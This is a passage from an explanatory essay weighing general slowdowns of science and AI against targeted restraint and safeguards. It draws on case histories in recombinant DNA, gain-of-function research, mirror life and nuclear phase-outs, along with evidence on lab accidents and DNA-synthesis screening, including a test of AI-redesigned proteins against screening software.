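Only Clancy's model tests anything like general caution, and only Gan's tests a slowdown in a single field:

| Estimate | Slowing everything | Slowing one field | Paying for safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clancy | Harmful unless extinction is fairly likely or the future is worth a great deal | Sensible in rare cases, though not modeled | Worth doing alongside faster science |
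| Forecasting Research Institute | Not considered | Not considered | Two measures remove most of the risk added by AI |
| Jones | Not considered | Stopping AI early makes sense if γ is 2 or more and lives don't get much longer | At least 1% of GDP a year for AI |
| Gan | Not considered | A year's delay helps greatly if safety research is productive | Necessary for most delays to help |

A rough way to weigh each slowdown is to divide the loss it causes by the reduction in risk. Under the experts' forecasts, pausing all science for a year gives up about one year of the world's present welfare for each percentage-point reduction in extinction risk. Under the superforecasters' forecasts, it gives up about 190 years. Gan's safety-first policy gives up about 0.2% of five years of AI services per percentage point, or about 1.4% if the risk at full speed is 10%.

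Much of this difference comes from how dangerous the researchers assumed each technology to be. But even if biology were as dangerous as the experts think, a general slowdown would give up the benefits of all science to delay one branch of it. It also wouldn't delay AI much, since companies do most of that research themselves.

Gan's price is probably too low, because he counts only the value of AI to customers. If AI would cure diseases and slow aging, a delay also leads to more deaths. On Bostrom's assumptions, where only people now alive count, a year's delay has to lower the risk by about 2.5 percentage points to be worthwhile. The safety-first policy far exceeds that threshold if full speed carries a 75% risk, and still lowers the risk by about 9 points if full speed carries a 10% risk. If safety research achieves nothing, even a well-timed early pause lowers a 10% risk by only about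 one point, which isn't enough.

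## Case histories of restraint in gene technology and nuclear power

Estimates of what a pause would achieve depend heavily on guesswork, but scientists, governments and voters have already stopped work that worried them in gene technology and nuclear power, and sometimes allowed it again later. None of the four cases below slowed technology in general, so they aren't direct evidence of what general caution would do. They are more useful for judging a fear common in the progress movement, that restraint aimed at one danger will spread to things that aren't dangerous.

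### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms. They called the result recombinant DNA and usually grew it in *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to combine bacterial DNA with DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumors in rodents. He postponed the experiment after colleagues asked what would happen if the bacteria escaped and infected people.

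In July 1974 Paul Berg and ten other scientists, including two inventors of the recombinant DNA method, published a letter asking biologists everywhere to postpone two kinds of experiment. One gave bacteria new toxins or new resistance to antibiotics, and the other put DNA from animal viruses into them. The signatories admitted that they had almost no evidence of harm. They wanted the delay to last until somebody had assessed the hazards or found a way to keep the organisms from spreading, and they called for an international meeting early the next year. As far as anyone knows, biologists complied.

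About 140 people, most of them biologists, met in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference center on the California coast. They replaced the moratorium with precautions that became stricter as the estimated danger rose. These included sealed rooms and weakened bacteria that could hardly survive outside a laboratory. The participants thought a few experiments were too dangerous to do even with these precautions. In June 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds most academic biomedical research in the United States, turned this approach into guidelines with four levels of physical containment, three levels of biological containment and six prohibited kinds of experiment.

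The moratorium had lasted about seven months. NIH then loosened the rules as evidence came in. Specialists in infectious disease concluded in 1977 that the laboratory strain of *E. coli* was too weak to cause an epidemic. Government scientists also tested one of the feared combinations, bacteria carrying a tumor virus's DNA, in a highly secure laboratory and found it far less infectious than the virus itself. Revisions from 1978 onward exempted much of the work, and by the early 1980s most of the rest needed only basic laboratory precautions.

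The restrictions mainly delayed particular teams. In 1978 a Harvard group trying to clone the human insulin gene had to work in a British military laboratory because the rules required the highest level of containment, and contamination ruined the attempt. A rival team working with the company Genentech made its gene chemically, which the rules restricted much less, and got bacteria to produce human insulin the same year. American regulators approved the drug in 1982. So the restraint doesn't seem to have much delayed patients' access to the most valuable early application, although it probably changed which team succeeded first.

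The pause in recombinant DNA research could easily have lasted longer. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted the riskier experiments at Harvard and MIT for about seven months, and in 1977 members of Congress introduced several bills to regulate the field. None passed, partly because biologists lobbied against them and partly because the evidence grew more reassuring.

The guidelines have lasted much longer than the fears behind them. In its *Request for Comment* (2026), NIH began to replace them after nearly 50 years, promising both to cover all biohazards and to remove red tape for low-risk research. The existing guidelines apply only to work with recombinant or synthetic genetic material, because the method was what worried people in 1976. They don't cover natural pathogens, however deadly, though other rules may. NIH now proposes to organize the rules around the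 danger instead, and its summary of the changes (2026) lists toxins, prions and natural agents that cause human disease among the additions.

### Gain-of-function research

In the Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens* (2025), "gain of function" means any mutation that gives an organism a new or enhanced ability. Such mutations often occur in nature, and scientists produce them for many purposes. Only a small part of this research could make a pathogen more likely to start a pandemic, and officials have struggled for over a decade to decide which research that includes.

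In 2012, after two laboratories had made bird flu spread more easily between mammals, influenza researchers voluntarily stopped some of this work for about a year. On October 17, 2014, the U.S. government paused new funding for projects likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more transmissible in mammals because of a series of accidents at government laboratories, according to NIH's *Funding Pause for Certain Types of Gain-of-Function Research Projects*. Scientific American's *U.S. Suspends Risky Disease Research* reported that the announcement surprised many researchers and left them unsure how to proceed. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who had long argued for tighter control of this research, called the announcement "really excellent news".

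The pause soon affected work that few people had in mind. MERS had recently emerged in the Middle East, and to test treatments, scientists needed small animals that could catch it. Making the virus infect such animals could count as making it more dangerous to mammals. Kanta Subbarao, a government virologist, said that the pause had affected this work, according to GBH's *Scientists Fight for Superbug Research as U.S. Pauses Funding* (2014). The White House had also asked researchers who already had funding to stop voluntarily, and some received what they described as cease-and-desist letters from NIH. The agency later let about half of the roughly 20 affected projects resume, including work on MERS.

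The government had promised to end the pause once it adopted a new policy, which it did in December 2017. Under the new process, a panel outside the funding agency judged whether the benefits of a proposed experiment justified the risk and whether a safer one could answer the same question. The panel reviewed only a few projects in its first five years. After Covid, critics asked why it had never examined US-funded experiments on bat coronaviruses in Wuhan.

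In May 2024 the White House issued broader rules for research on risky pathogens. According to University of Nebraska Medical Center's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024), they covered more experiments than before but fewer than a draft from the previous year, which many scientists had feared would catch low-risk pathogens. Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025) describes how universities prepared to follow the new rules from May 6, 2025. On May 5, President Trump signed an executive order directing officials to write another policy and to suspend dangerous gain-of-function research in the meantime.

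Lipsitch again supported tighter rules, but more cautiously. The Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health noted that several experts thought the order's wording was vague and broad enough to stop studies with little risk and large potential benefits. In June 2025, NIH began ending support for projects in countries of concern or with inadequate oversight, and suspending the other projects that met the order's definition.

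Tuberculosis researchers lost the most. The Treatment Action Group, which campaigns for research on HIV and tuberculosis, counted at least 22 suspended tuberculosis awards. Many were basic studies of how the bacterium interacts with the human immune system, which could help scientists find targets for drugs and vaccines. Officials had flagged 12 of the suspended awards under a category about making pathogens resistant to treatment, which can easily include work on drug-resistant tuberculosis. Tuberculosis kills more than a million people a year, but it spreads slowly and doctors can usually cure it, so it is an unlikely source of a sudden pandemic. A deputy director of NIH had flagged another 172 awards for possible suspension. In a letter on behalf of 40 organizations, ASM (2025), formerly the American Society for Microbiology, warned that the suspensions left the country more vulnerable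 to infectious disease.

Opponents of gain-of-function research weren't satisfied either. Reason (2025) reported in September that the White House had missed its own deadline for the new policy. Bryce Nickels, a geneticist who had briefly advised NIH on the drafts, saw no practical reason for the delay. By then the government had held up tuberculosis research for months and still hadn't decided which experiments to stop.

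The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, released in July 2026, forbids federal funding for research that meets two conditions. The work must aim at, achieve or have a substantial risk of achieving at least one of seven outcomes, such as helping a pathogen spread, evade immunity or resist treatment, or bringing back an extinct one. The work must also be capable of causing serious harm to society, such as a surge of patients that impairs the health system or large trade losses in farming. If a project might meet both conditions, a new review body must confirm that it doesn't before an agency can fund it.

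Scientists who fail to recognize and report dangerous work can lose federal funding for up to five years, so a cautious university may avoid any research that might count as dangerous. Officials left room for some useful research by telling reviewers to weigh its value for medicines and vaccines, and by exempting most purely computational work. The policy applies directly only to federally funded work, but universities that receive federal money must also report what they do with other funds.

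The rules changed a great deal between 2014 and 2026:

| | 2014 pause | 2025 suspension | 2026 funding ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which pathogens | Influenza, SARS and MERS viruses | Any | Any |
| What would end it | Adoption of a new policy | New guidance and a review body | Nothing specified, but officials must review the policy at least every four years |
| How long it lasted | 38 months | At least 16 months | No end date |

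The 2025 suspension continued after the policy appeared. According to NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), flagged projects must wait until agencies issue guidance and set up the review body. Agencies have 120 days for the guidance and 90 for the review body, according to Cobb's *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* (2026). In September, 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026) reported that 40 projects were still on hold, about half of them on tuberculosis. Some of the others studied antibodies and did not directly involve a pathogen.

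The end of each suspension has depended on officials finishing their paperwork, so a project can wait a year without anyone learning more about whether it is safe. The biologists at Asilomar also set their moratorium to end after a meeting, but they chose the date in advance and had to attend.

Lipsitch, who had welcomed the pause in 2014, thought the 2026 policy could turn out anywhere "from too permissive to too restrictive", according to the Society of Environmental Journalists' *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*. Allen Segal of ASM preferred specific safety measures to targeted restraint. In CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, he said he wanted the government to pay for safer facilities and better training instead of risking a ban on research that detects, prevents and treats disease.

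Progress advocates can fairly cite this history, because a temporary pause on work with three viruses grew within twelve years into an open-ended ban that could apply to any microbe. But some of that growth had a good reason. A fixed list leaves out any danger its writers didn't foresee, while officials who judge research by its consequences can cover new dangers. The drawback is that researchers then find it harder to know in advance what is allowed. NIH supports tens of thousands of projects, so the suspended ones are a tiny part of biology, but the suspensions still matter to people waiting for better tuberculosis drugs.

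We can't weigh that loss against the benefit, because nobody will ever know whether any of the halted experiments would have started a pandemic, and it's quite possible that none would have.

### Mirror life

Most of the molecules in living things could exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right gloves. Life on Earth builds its proteins and DNA from only one form of each. Mirror life would be an organism made entirely from the opposite forms. Nobody has built one, and most scientists who have studied the question think doing so would take at least ten years.

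In December 2024, 38 scientists, some of whom had hoped to create mirror cells themselves, published a warning about mirror bacteria in the journal *Science*, along with a technical report of about 300 pages. They argued that immune systems, and the viruses and predators that keep bacteria in check, recognize other organisms largely by the shapes of their molecules. Mirror bacteria might escape all of them, so they could cause lethal infections in people, animals and plants and spread through the environment with little to stop them.

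The signatories asked researchers not to create mirror bacteria, and funders not to pay for the work, unless compelling evidence emerged that it would be safe. This is the reversed burden of proof that Crawford objected to in 2021, but it applies only to one kind of organism, which doesn't exist yet.

That condition seems very hard to meet. Researchers can study how immune cells react to individual mirror molecules, but a full test would require creating a living mirror bacterium, which might itself cause the disaster they are trying to avoid. In the 1970s, by contrast, biologists could test one of their worst fears in a secure laboratory and relax the rules when the result was reassuring.

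Stopping work on mirror organisms has meant giving up very little so far, since no company sells them and no patient depends on them. The signatories also wanted work on individual mirror molecules to continue. Chemists can make these one at a time, and some may be useful as drugs because the body breaks them down slowly. At meetings in Paris and Manchester in 2025, scientists discussed which steps between a useful molecule and a living cell should be off limits. A mirror version of a cell's protein-making machinery, for example, could make such drugs cheaper but would also bring scientists much closer to making a mirror organism. If regulators prohibit earlier steps, society will give up more benefits.

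The US policy of July 2026 is the clearest government action so far. A footnote to its definition of dangerous research includes the creation of mirror organisms, so federal agencies may not fund that work. No government had yet passed a law specifically banning it, according to 虎嗅网, and scientists disagreed about whether a ban makes sense at this stage.

This case comes closest of the four to an existential risk. It is also some evidence that people can foresee dangerous technologies in time. The technology's would-be inventors described a possible disaster while it was still easy to avoid, whereas David Collingridge thought that a technology is easy to change only while nobody knows its effects. We don't know whether the would-be inventors were right about the danger, and we won't find out if everyone follows their advice.

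### Germany's nuclear phase-out

Critics of technological caution cite nuclear power more often than any other example. Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha measured part of the cost of that caution in Germany, where nuclear plants supplied about a quarter of the electricity before 2011.

*The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out*, a working paper by Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2020), traces the history of the phase-out. Germans had protested at nuclear sites since the 1970s, and in 1986 fallout from the Chernobyl disaster reached much of the country. A coalition of Social Democrats and Greens took office in 1998, banned new reactors and negotiated a plan to close the existing ones by 2022. Angela Merkel's government later extended the lives of the newest reactors into the 2030s.

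Then, in March 2011, a tsunami caused meltdowns at the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan. About 250,000 people protested across Germany in the following days and weeks. Merkel's government suspended the extensions and took eight older reactors offline for tests. By the end of May it had decided to close those eight permanently and the other nine by 2022. After that decision, passing a safety test could no longer reopen the eight reactors. The last three reactors ran until April 2023.

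Jarvis and his coauthors estimated how Germany would have produced its electricity if the closed reactors had kept running. They trained a machine learning model on hourly data about demand, fuel prices, renewable output and transmission limits, then used it to predict each power plant's hourly output with and without the closures. The difference between the two predictions is the estimated effect of the phase-out. It is easier to treat the closures as the cause of what followed because politicians closed the reactors in response to an accident in another country, not because the reactors had become less profitable.

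Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha found in the published version of *The private and external costs of Germany’s nuclear phase-out* that coal plants and net imports replaced most of the lost nuclear power. They estimated the cost to society at €3 to €8 billion a year, roughly €40 to €100 per person in Germany. Most of that cost comes from early deaths caused by air pollution from burning fossil fuels.

The extra deaths don't show up as a rise in pollution, because German coal plants produced about the same amount of electricity between 2010 and 2017. But renewable capacity more than doubled over that period. If the reactors had stayed open, the new wind and solar power would have replaced coal instead of nuclear power, and Germany could have avoided those deaths. Some other raw figures also seem to contradict the harm, but they too reflect the growth in renewables. Average wholesale prices fell from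 about $71 to $42 per megawatt-hour, and the country's net exports grew almost tenfold.

The closures also reduced nuclear waste and the chance of an accident. By about 2020 the world's nuclear plants had run for roughly 18,000 reactor-years, with two accidents on the scale of Chernobyl or Fukushima. At roughly that rate, the ten reactors that Germany closed by 2017 would have had such an accident about once in 900 years. If an accident cost €200 billion, closing them saved an average of about €0.2 billion a year. Even if it cost a trillion euros, the saving would be only €1.1 billion a year. So Jarvis and his coauthors seem right that one would have to overestimate the danger considerably to justify the closures, at least by this kind of accounting.

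Their exact figure is less certain. The working paper put the cost at about $12 billion a year, well above the published range. Such estimates depend on how many deaths a given amount of pollution causes and what monetary value each death is given. The researchers also had to estimate what would have happened without the closures. The yearly cost has probably fallen since 2019, when their data end, because Germany now burns much less coal.

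Nonetheless, 81% of Germans supported the policy in a 2015 survey. Deschenes (2022), in *Out of phase*, suggests that people remember Chernobyl and can easily picture a nuclear accident, while hardly anyone can trace a death from lung or heart disease to a particular power plant. Voters can therefore keep a restraint for many years without noticing most of the harm it does them.

### Japan after Fukushima

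Japan gradually shut down all its reactors after the accident, and from September 2013 to August 2015 it ran none. Utilities burned imported fossil fuels instead, and electricity prices rose by as much as 38% in some regions. In a 2019 working paper, the economists Matthew Neidell, Shinsuke Uchida and Marcella Veronesi used the regional differences in these increases, which depended partly on how much each region had relied on nuclear power.

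After the Fukushima accident, Japan shut down its nuclear plants and electricity prices rose. Neidell and his coauthors estimated how electricity use responded to the price increases, and then how deaths changed at different temperatures. People used less energy when it became more expensive, and more of them died during very cold weather, as Jarvis and colleagues also note. Neidell and his coauthors estimated at least 1,280 extra deaths between 2011 and 2014 in 21 large cities, which contain about 28% of Japan's population. If the rest of the country responded in the same way, the total would be about 4,600. They concluded that stopping nuclear power had killed more people than the accident.

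This figure leaves out air pollution, so the true toll may be higher. But the government was also urging everyone to save electricity, and people may have turned down their heating partly for that reason. If these appeals led people to save more where prices rose more, the figure would include some deaths that the price increases did not cause. The cost of imported fuel also depended on world markets and the exchange rate.

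After an earthquake and three meltdowns, engineers had good reason to inspect Japan's other plants, so the estimate doesn't show that the initial shutdown was wrong. The harm grew because the shutdown lasted for years. A new regulator issued stricter standards in 2013, and a reactor could restart once it met them and its operator obtained local consent. By the end of 2024, 14 of the 54 reactors that Japan had before the accident were running again. Unlike Germany, Japan gave its utilities a way to end the restraint, but the process was very slow.

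### How much the nuclear case proves

Collier calls the overregulation of American nuclear power a terrible policy mistake, but in Collier and Crawford she says the fear behind it grew out of reasonable concerns about nuclear weapons and fallout from Cold War tests. Those tests had spread radioactive material across the world, and governments had often played down the risk, so people had some reason to distrust official assurances about reactors.

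But opposing reactors did little to reduce the danger from weapons. Fear of nuclear war had shifted to a related technology that was much less dangerous and much easier to stop. The world's stock of nuclear warheads kept growing until the mid-1980s, when it reached about 70,000, while American utilities ordered no new reactors for about 30 years after 1978. Power plants and weapons are partly linked, because a country can use civilian technology as a step toward a bomb. India's first nuclear test, in 1974, used plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. International inspections and controls on enrichment and reprocessing address that link directly, whereas closing German power stations does very little about it.

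Nuclear power also stalled for reasons other than fear. American utilities began canceling reactors several years before the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, because interest rates were high and demand for electricity was growing more slowly than they had expected. New safety rules after the accident added delays and expensive changes to plants already under construction. Poor project management can cause similar delays and expense by itself. The two newest reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia cost more than $30 billion, over twice the original estimate, and opened about seven years late. Their builders started work before finishing the detailed design, and the main contractor went bankrupt during construction. The studies of Germany and Japan mostly avoid the problem of separating the effects of fear from these other causes, because they deal with reactors that were already built.

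A supporter of restraint on AI or engineered viruses could accept everything in these studies and still object to the comparison. A reactor accident can kill many people and ruin a region, but it can't end civilization, so it makes sense to compare expected deaths on each side. When the worst outcome is extinction, whether restraint is justified depends on how much the future is worth. We can't work that out from the German figures or the other three cases, since none of the restrained technologies has caused an existential catastrophe.

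The nuclear case shows that caution is not always safe. The German and Japanese governments avoided the risk of nuclear power but exposed their people to a larger risk, and some died as a result.

### Why one restraint stayed narrow

Biologists lifted the recombinant DNA moratorium within a year and most of the stricter rules within about ten. Germany closed its whole nuclear industry. The cases differ in several ways that might explain this:

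| Case | Who asked for or imposed restraint | How people can learn about the danger | How finely the rules can adjust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA | Biologists who wanted to do the experiments | Laboratory tests within a few years | Several levels of containment |
| Gain-of-function research | Mostly governments, after accidents and a pandemic | Slowly, because outbreaks are rare and their origins disputed | Project by project, but with a ban above the line |
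| Mirror life | Some of the scientists who might have built it | Partly, from separate molecules | Stage by stage, if people agree on the stages |
| German nuclear power | Protesters, voters and politicians | Very slowly, because major accidents are rare | Reactor by reactor in principle, but the government closed them all |

The people who restrained recombinant DNA research lost something every day that they waited. They had a strong reason to define the danger narrowly, find out whether it was real and get back to work. This also made them suspect judges of their own safety, which is why the Cambridge council stepped in. German voters had no comparable reason to revisit their decision, since most of them never noticed the cost. (The AI executives who now want a slower pace resemble the biologists in having to give something up, although they also have rivals to hold back.)

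Biologists could also find out within months whether a weakened bacterium survived outside the laboratory, and a reassuring result justified moving an experiment down one containment level. But ten years without a serious nuclear accident in one country reveals very little about whether its plants are safe, because such accidents are rare even if the plants are dangerous. Germans who feared reactors in 1975 had seen little evidence against that fear by 1985, and the Chernobyl accident in 1986 gave them more reason for it.

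The graded rules helped because nobody had to choose between forbidding the research and declaring it safe. Regulators could admit and correct small mistakes. Closing a reactor is much harder to undo, since the owner dismisses the staff and starts dismantling the plant. The new American rules for gain-of-function research draw a sharp boundary between forbidden and permitted work, so a great deal depends on how a reviewer classifies a project.

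Restraint on gene technology later became broad and long-lasting in Europe, for some of the same reasons as in German nuclear power. In the late 1990s several European governments blocked new approvals of genetically modified crops, and the European Union approved almost none from 1998 to 2004. The crops came from the same basic methods that scientists had debated at Asilomar, but European shoppers saw little benefit in them, distrusted regulators after the mad cow crisis, and could buy ordinary food instead.

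The biologists were also lucky that the danger they feared turned out to be small. If tests in the 1970s had shown that the altered bacteria could spread and cause cancer, the biologists would have been right to keep the moratorium, and it might still be in force. A short restraint succeeds only when the danger is small or people have found a way to control it. Mirror life may turn out to need permanent restraint.

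## Tests of safeguards in laboratories and gene synthesis

Allen Segal wanted safer facilities and better training instead of research bans. Both sides of this dispute accept such measures, so the open questions are how well they work and what they cost.

Biosafety means preventing accidents with germs, and biosecurity means preventing people from stealing or misusing them. A sealed cabinet that keeps a technician from breathing in a virus is a biosafety measure, while a lock on the freezer is mostly a biosecurity measure. Laboratories use four levels of containment, depending on how dangerous the germs are:

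| Level | Typical germs | Main precautions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Harmless strains, such as those in school experiments | Hand washing and an ordinary bench |
| 2 | Germs that cause mostly treatable illness, such as *Salmonella* | Gloves, limited access, and ventilated cabinets for work that creates spray |
| 3 | Germs that can cause serious disease through the air, such as tuberculosis | Two sets of self-closing doors, and air that flows inward from the corridor |
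| 4 | Deadly germs with few treatments, such as Ebola | Suits with their own air supply or gas-tight cabinets, in an isolated area |

### What the accident records contain

*Laboratory-acquired infections and pathogen escapes worldwide between 2000 and 2021* (Blacksell, Dhawan and colleagues, 2023) searched journals, databases and online reports for laboratory accidents. It found 309 people infected through laboratory work, eight of whom died. It also found 16 escapes, in which a germ got past its containment, and in 12 of these the germ left the laboratory.

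Most of the infections had little to do with pandemics. Half involved *Salmonella* Typhimurium, a common cause of food poisoning, and 109 of those came from one outbreak among students and laboratory staff across 38 US states. Only three of the 309 involved germs from the most dangerous group. Blacksell and colleagues suggest this is partly because stricter rules apply to those germs and fewer people handle them.

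In 2019 a vaccine factory in Lanzhou, China, used expired disinfectant, and bacteria escaped and infected 10,528 people with brucellosis, a disease people usually catch from livestock. This escape made far more people ill than all the other accidents combined. Brucellosis hardly ever spreads from person to person, so the outbreak could not grow into a pandemic.

SARS spreads between people, and within nine months of the end of the 2003 epidemic, laboratory workers in Singapore, Taiwan and Beijing had caught it in three separate accidents. The Beijing accident led to 11 cases and exposed 747 people. The Taiwanese laboratory was working at biosafety level 4, according to *Biorisk Management in High-Containment Laboratories*, so even the strictest containment doesn't rule out an accident.

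About 69% of the infections followed procedural errors, such as choosing the wrong protective equipment or sniffing a dish of bacteria. Needle injuries and spills caused about 7% each. Faulty engineering caused escapes less often, though in 2007 damaged drains at a British site let foot-and-mouth virus reach nearby farms. In 2014, staff moving a laboratory at NIH found forgotten vials of smallpox virus in cold storage.

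The true number of accidents is certainly higher. The United States accounts for 238 of the 309 infections, probably mainly because Americans report more of them. Chatham House's *Laboratory accidents and biocontainment breaches* notes that few countries require laboratories to report accidents. *Risk factors and mitigation strategies of laboratory-acquired infections* (Dhawan, Muluneh and colleagues, 2025) extended the period to 2024 and counted 712 infections. Three more years of accidents can't easily explain the increase, so the first search probably missed many infections.

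Official reports give a better idea of the rate. *Containing the accidental laboratory escape of potential pandemic influenza viruses*, a 2013 paper, cites 639 reports of possible releases of regulated germs and toxins in the United States from 2004 to 2010. Eleven involved infected workers, none of whom died or infected anyone else. About 10,600 people had permission to work with these materials in 2010, which implies roughly one infection for every 6,800 years of work.

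That rate may be tolerable for anthrax, which almost never passes between people. But if 500 people worked with a virus that could start a pandemic and had accidents at the same rate, one of them would catch it about every 14 years. This estimate is crude because the figures combine many germs and several levels of containment. It suggests that ordinary good practice is enough for most microbiology but perhaps not for the few experiments that people want to ban.

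### What makes laboratories safer

Laboratory work seems to have become much safer since the mid-twentieth century. A 1951 survey of about 5,000 American laboratories found 1,342 infections and 39 deaths. In an early study of typhoid infections in laboratories, 16 of the 23 cases with an identified cause came from workers sucking liquid into a glass tube by mouth. Laboratories gave up this habit, and fatal bacterial infections became much rarer after they introduced better ventilated cabinets in the 1960s. Antibiotics and vaccines also improved over the same decades, so we can't credit the whole decline to biosafety.

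Evidence for newer precautions is thin. In a 2008 review, Kimman, Smit and Klein found that many practices rested on experience and expert judgment, and that data on how well equipment and procedures contain germs were "scarce and fragmented". Engineers can test a filter by blowing particles at it, but testing whether a training course prevents infections is much harder because infections are rare. At the American rate, a trial that followed 10,000 workers for five years would record only about seven infections.

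Researchers can test safeguards by measuring common accidents, such as needle injuries. After a US law required hospitals to use safer needles, needle injuries among hospital staff fell by more than a third in 2001. Safer needles work even when the person holding them is tired or distracted, which may be an advantage over training. *Laboratory-acquired infections in Canada from 2016 to 2021* (El Jaouhari, Striha and colleagues, 2022) described nine incidents, and most of the people infected were highly educated and had years of experience. This suggests that training alone won't prevent every mistake, though it doesn't prove that training is useless, since most laboratory staff are experienced anyway.

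Blacksell and colleagues wanted formal worldwide reporting of accidents and an investigation into the cause of each one. This would cost little compared with a new high-containment laboratory and wouldn't stop any experiments. It would also help researchers learn which precautions work, as airlines and their regulators have learned from plane crashes.

### How companies screen DNA orders

Safer laboratories do little to stop someone who intends to cause harm and can order genetic material by post. Biologists routinely buy DNA from companies that make it to order. The synthetic DNA that scientists used to build a poliovirus in 2002 cost $300,000 and would cost less than $1,000 today, according to *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026), a strategy for making DNA purchases safer. The Institute for Progress, which belongs to the progress movement, published the strategy, and staff at Sentinel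 Bio, a nonprofit that funds biosecurity, worked on it, so the two communities already cooperate on at least this measure.

A gene synthesis company that screens its orders uses software to compare each requested sequence with a database of sequences from dangerous germs and toxins. The company also checks whether the customer is genuine, for example by looking at the person's employer and publications and at sanctions lists. If something looks wrong, an employee asks what the DNA is for, and the company can refuse the order or report it to the police.

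Private companies developed the first screening software in the mid-2000s, according to *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026). An international group of manufacturers has voluntarily screened orders for more than a decade, but many of the roughly 200 companies worldwide that make gene-length DNA don't belong to it. A company that screens pays for the checks, while the benefit goes to everyone who might otherwise have caught a disease made with synthetic DNA. The danger also seems remote to many companies, because nobody is known to have used synthetic DNA to build a biological weapon.

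Audits suggest that voluntary screening often fails. A 2025 study found that many companies shipped potentially dangerous sequences without adequate checks. Critics disputed its methods, but IFP reports that several unpublished studies, done with help from industry and governments, confirmed the general problem. The people behind the strategy had themselves received a short fragment of the Ebola genome at a shared office without being asked any questions.

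The Engineering Biology Research Consortium, a nonprofit, has planned a broader audit. Under its *End-to-End Stress Testing (E2EST) of DNA Synthesis Screening*, a team would submit fake orders from fake customers through companies' normal channels, then publish the results without naming the companies. Naming the companies that failed would pressure them to improve, but it would also show criminals where to place orders, so outsiders won't see the most useful results.

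### How much coverage is enough

IFP's targets for 2030 are for more than 80% of suppliers to screen both orders and customers, and for 90% to recognize dangerous sequences in realistic tests. If the 90% applies to the suppliers that screen, an attacker who chose a supplier at random would have about a 72% chance of picking one that could recognize the order as dangerous. The strategy relies on the risk of an investigation to deter many people from trying.

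It compares this with LoJack, a hidden radio transmitter that helps police find stolen cars. Car theft fell sharply in cities that introduced it, although fewer than 2% of cars had one, because thieves couldn't tell which. The comparison makes partial coverage look better than it is. A thief who steals 50 cars has about a 64% chance of taking at least one with a transmitter, but someone planning a biological attack might place only a few orders. In IFP's own threat model, raising coverage from 10% to 20% achieves almost nothing. Screening starts to help a lot only once more than half of suppliers take part, which is the main reason for making it compulsory.

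### AI-designed proteins

Screening software looks for sequences that resemble known dangers. AI can now redesign a protein so that its sequence looks quite different but the protein may still do the same job. In *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues (2025) tested whether such redesigns would evade the software. Working entirely on computers, they created more than 70,000 variants of 72 harmful proteins and ran them through four screening programs, which missed thousands of the variants.

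The researchers worked with the software's developers on a fix before they published. In a second trial, the updated programs caught 97% of the most dangerous variants, according to GlobalSpec. "Most dangerous" here means predicted by computer to be most likely to work like the original protein. Nobody made the proteins, so some of the 3% that the programs missed might have been harmless.

*The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* (Horvitz, 2026) describes a harder follow-up test of four updated programs, using much shorter pieces of such sequences. Two of the programs reliably recognized pieces of only 50 nucleotides (the chemical letters of DNA) without further changes, and upgrades improved the other two.

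This is one of the better results for specific safety measures. Researchers found a weakness that AI protein design had created, and developers repaired most of it without anyone having to stop using the technology. But the repair helps only at companies that install it, and it covers variants of proteins already known to be harmful. An outside expert quoted by the Science Media Centre thought it would be harder to predict which entirely new proteins might be dangerous.

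Even supporters of screening don't expect it to remain strong forever. Writing for Sentinel Bio in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, Monrad, Schmitt and Alexanian (2026) say that recent advances have made checks on gene-length orders insufficient by themselves, and that AI agents may make many current procedures inadequate unless developers update them. They remain optimistic but say they would give screening a lower priority if it stopped being effective. Their candor is reassuring because a funder that has spent years promoting a measure has reasons to overlook its weaknesses.

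### The law in late 2026

In 2024 the US government told researchers with federal life-science funding to buy synthetic DNA only from companies that screened orders, and companies could attest to their own screening. A presidential order in May 2025 required officials to revise or replace these rules. The new policy appeared on November 5, 2026, 15 months after the deadline.

*New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, an analysis by two biosecurity specialists at the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), describes the new requirements. Suppliers must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides with software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified. They must also check customers, report suspicious orders and keep records for at least eight years. The rules also cover benchtop synthesizers, which make DNA in a customer's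 own laboratory and must refuse any job that verified software hasn't approved. Researchers who break the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years.

The policy takes full effect in October 2027. It doesn't apply to private companies, individuals or laboratories that take no federal money, and a supplier that sells only to them has little reason to pay for screening. Two bipartisan bills in Congress would go further. The Senate bill, which Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced, would cover every supplier with US customers and require audits, according to AEI's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech*.

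Europe has moved more slowly toward binding rules. The European Commission's proposed Biotech Act would loosen many regulations but make screening compulsory. The British government published voluntary guidance in 2024 and has since made mandatory screening a priority. IFP wrote in June 2026 that governments had not yet put such mandates into practice.

| Place | Position | Who has to comply |
|---|---|---|
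| United States | Policy of November 2026, with full effect in October 2027 | Researchers with federal life-science funding, and suppliers who want their business |
| European Union | Screening rules in a proposed law | Nobody until the law passes and takes effect |
| United Kingdom | Voluntary guidance, with plans for a mandate | Nobody yet |

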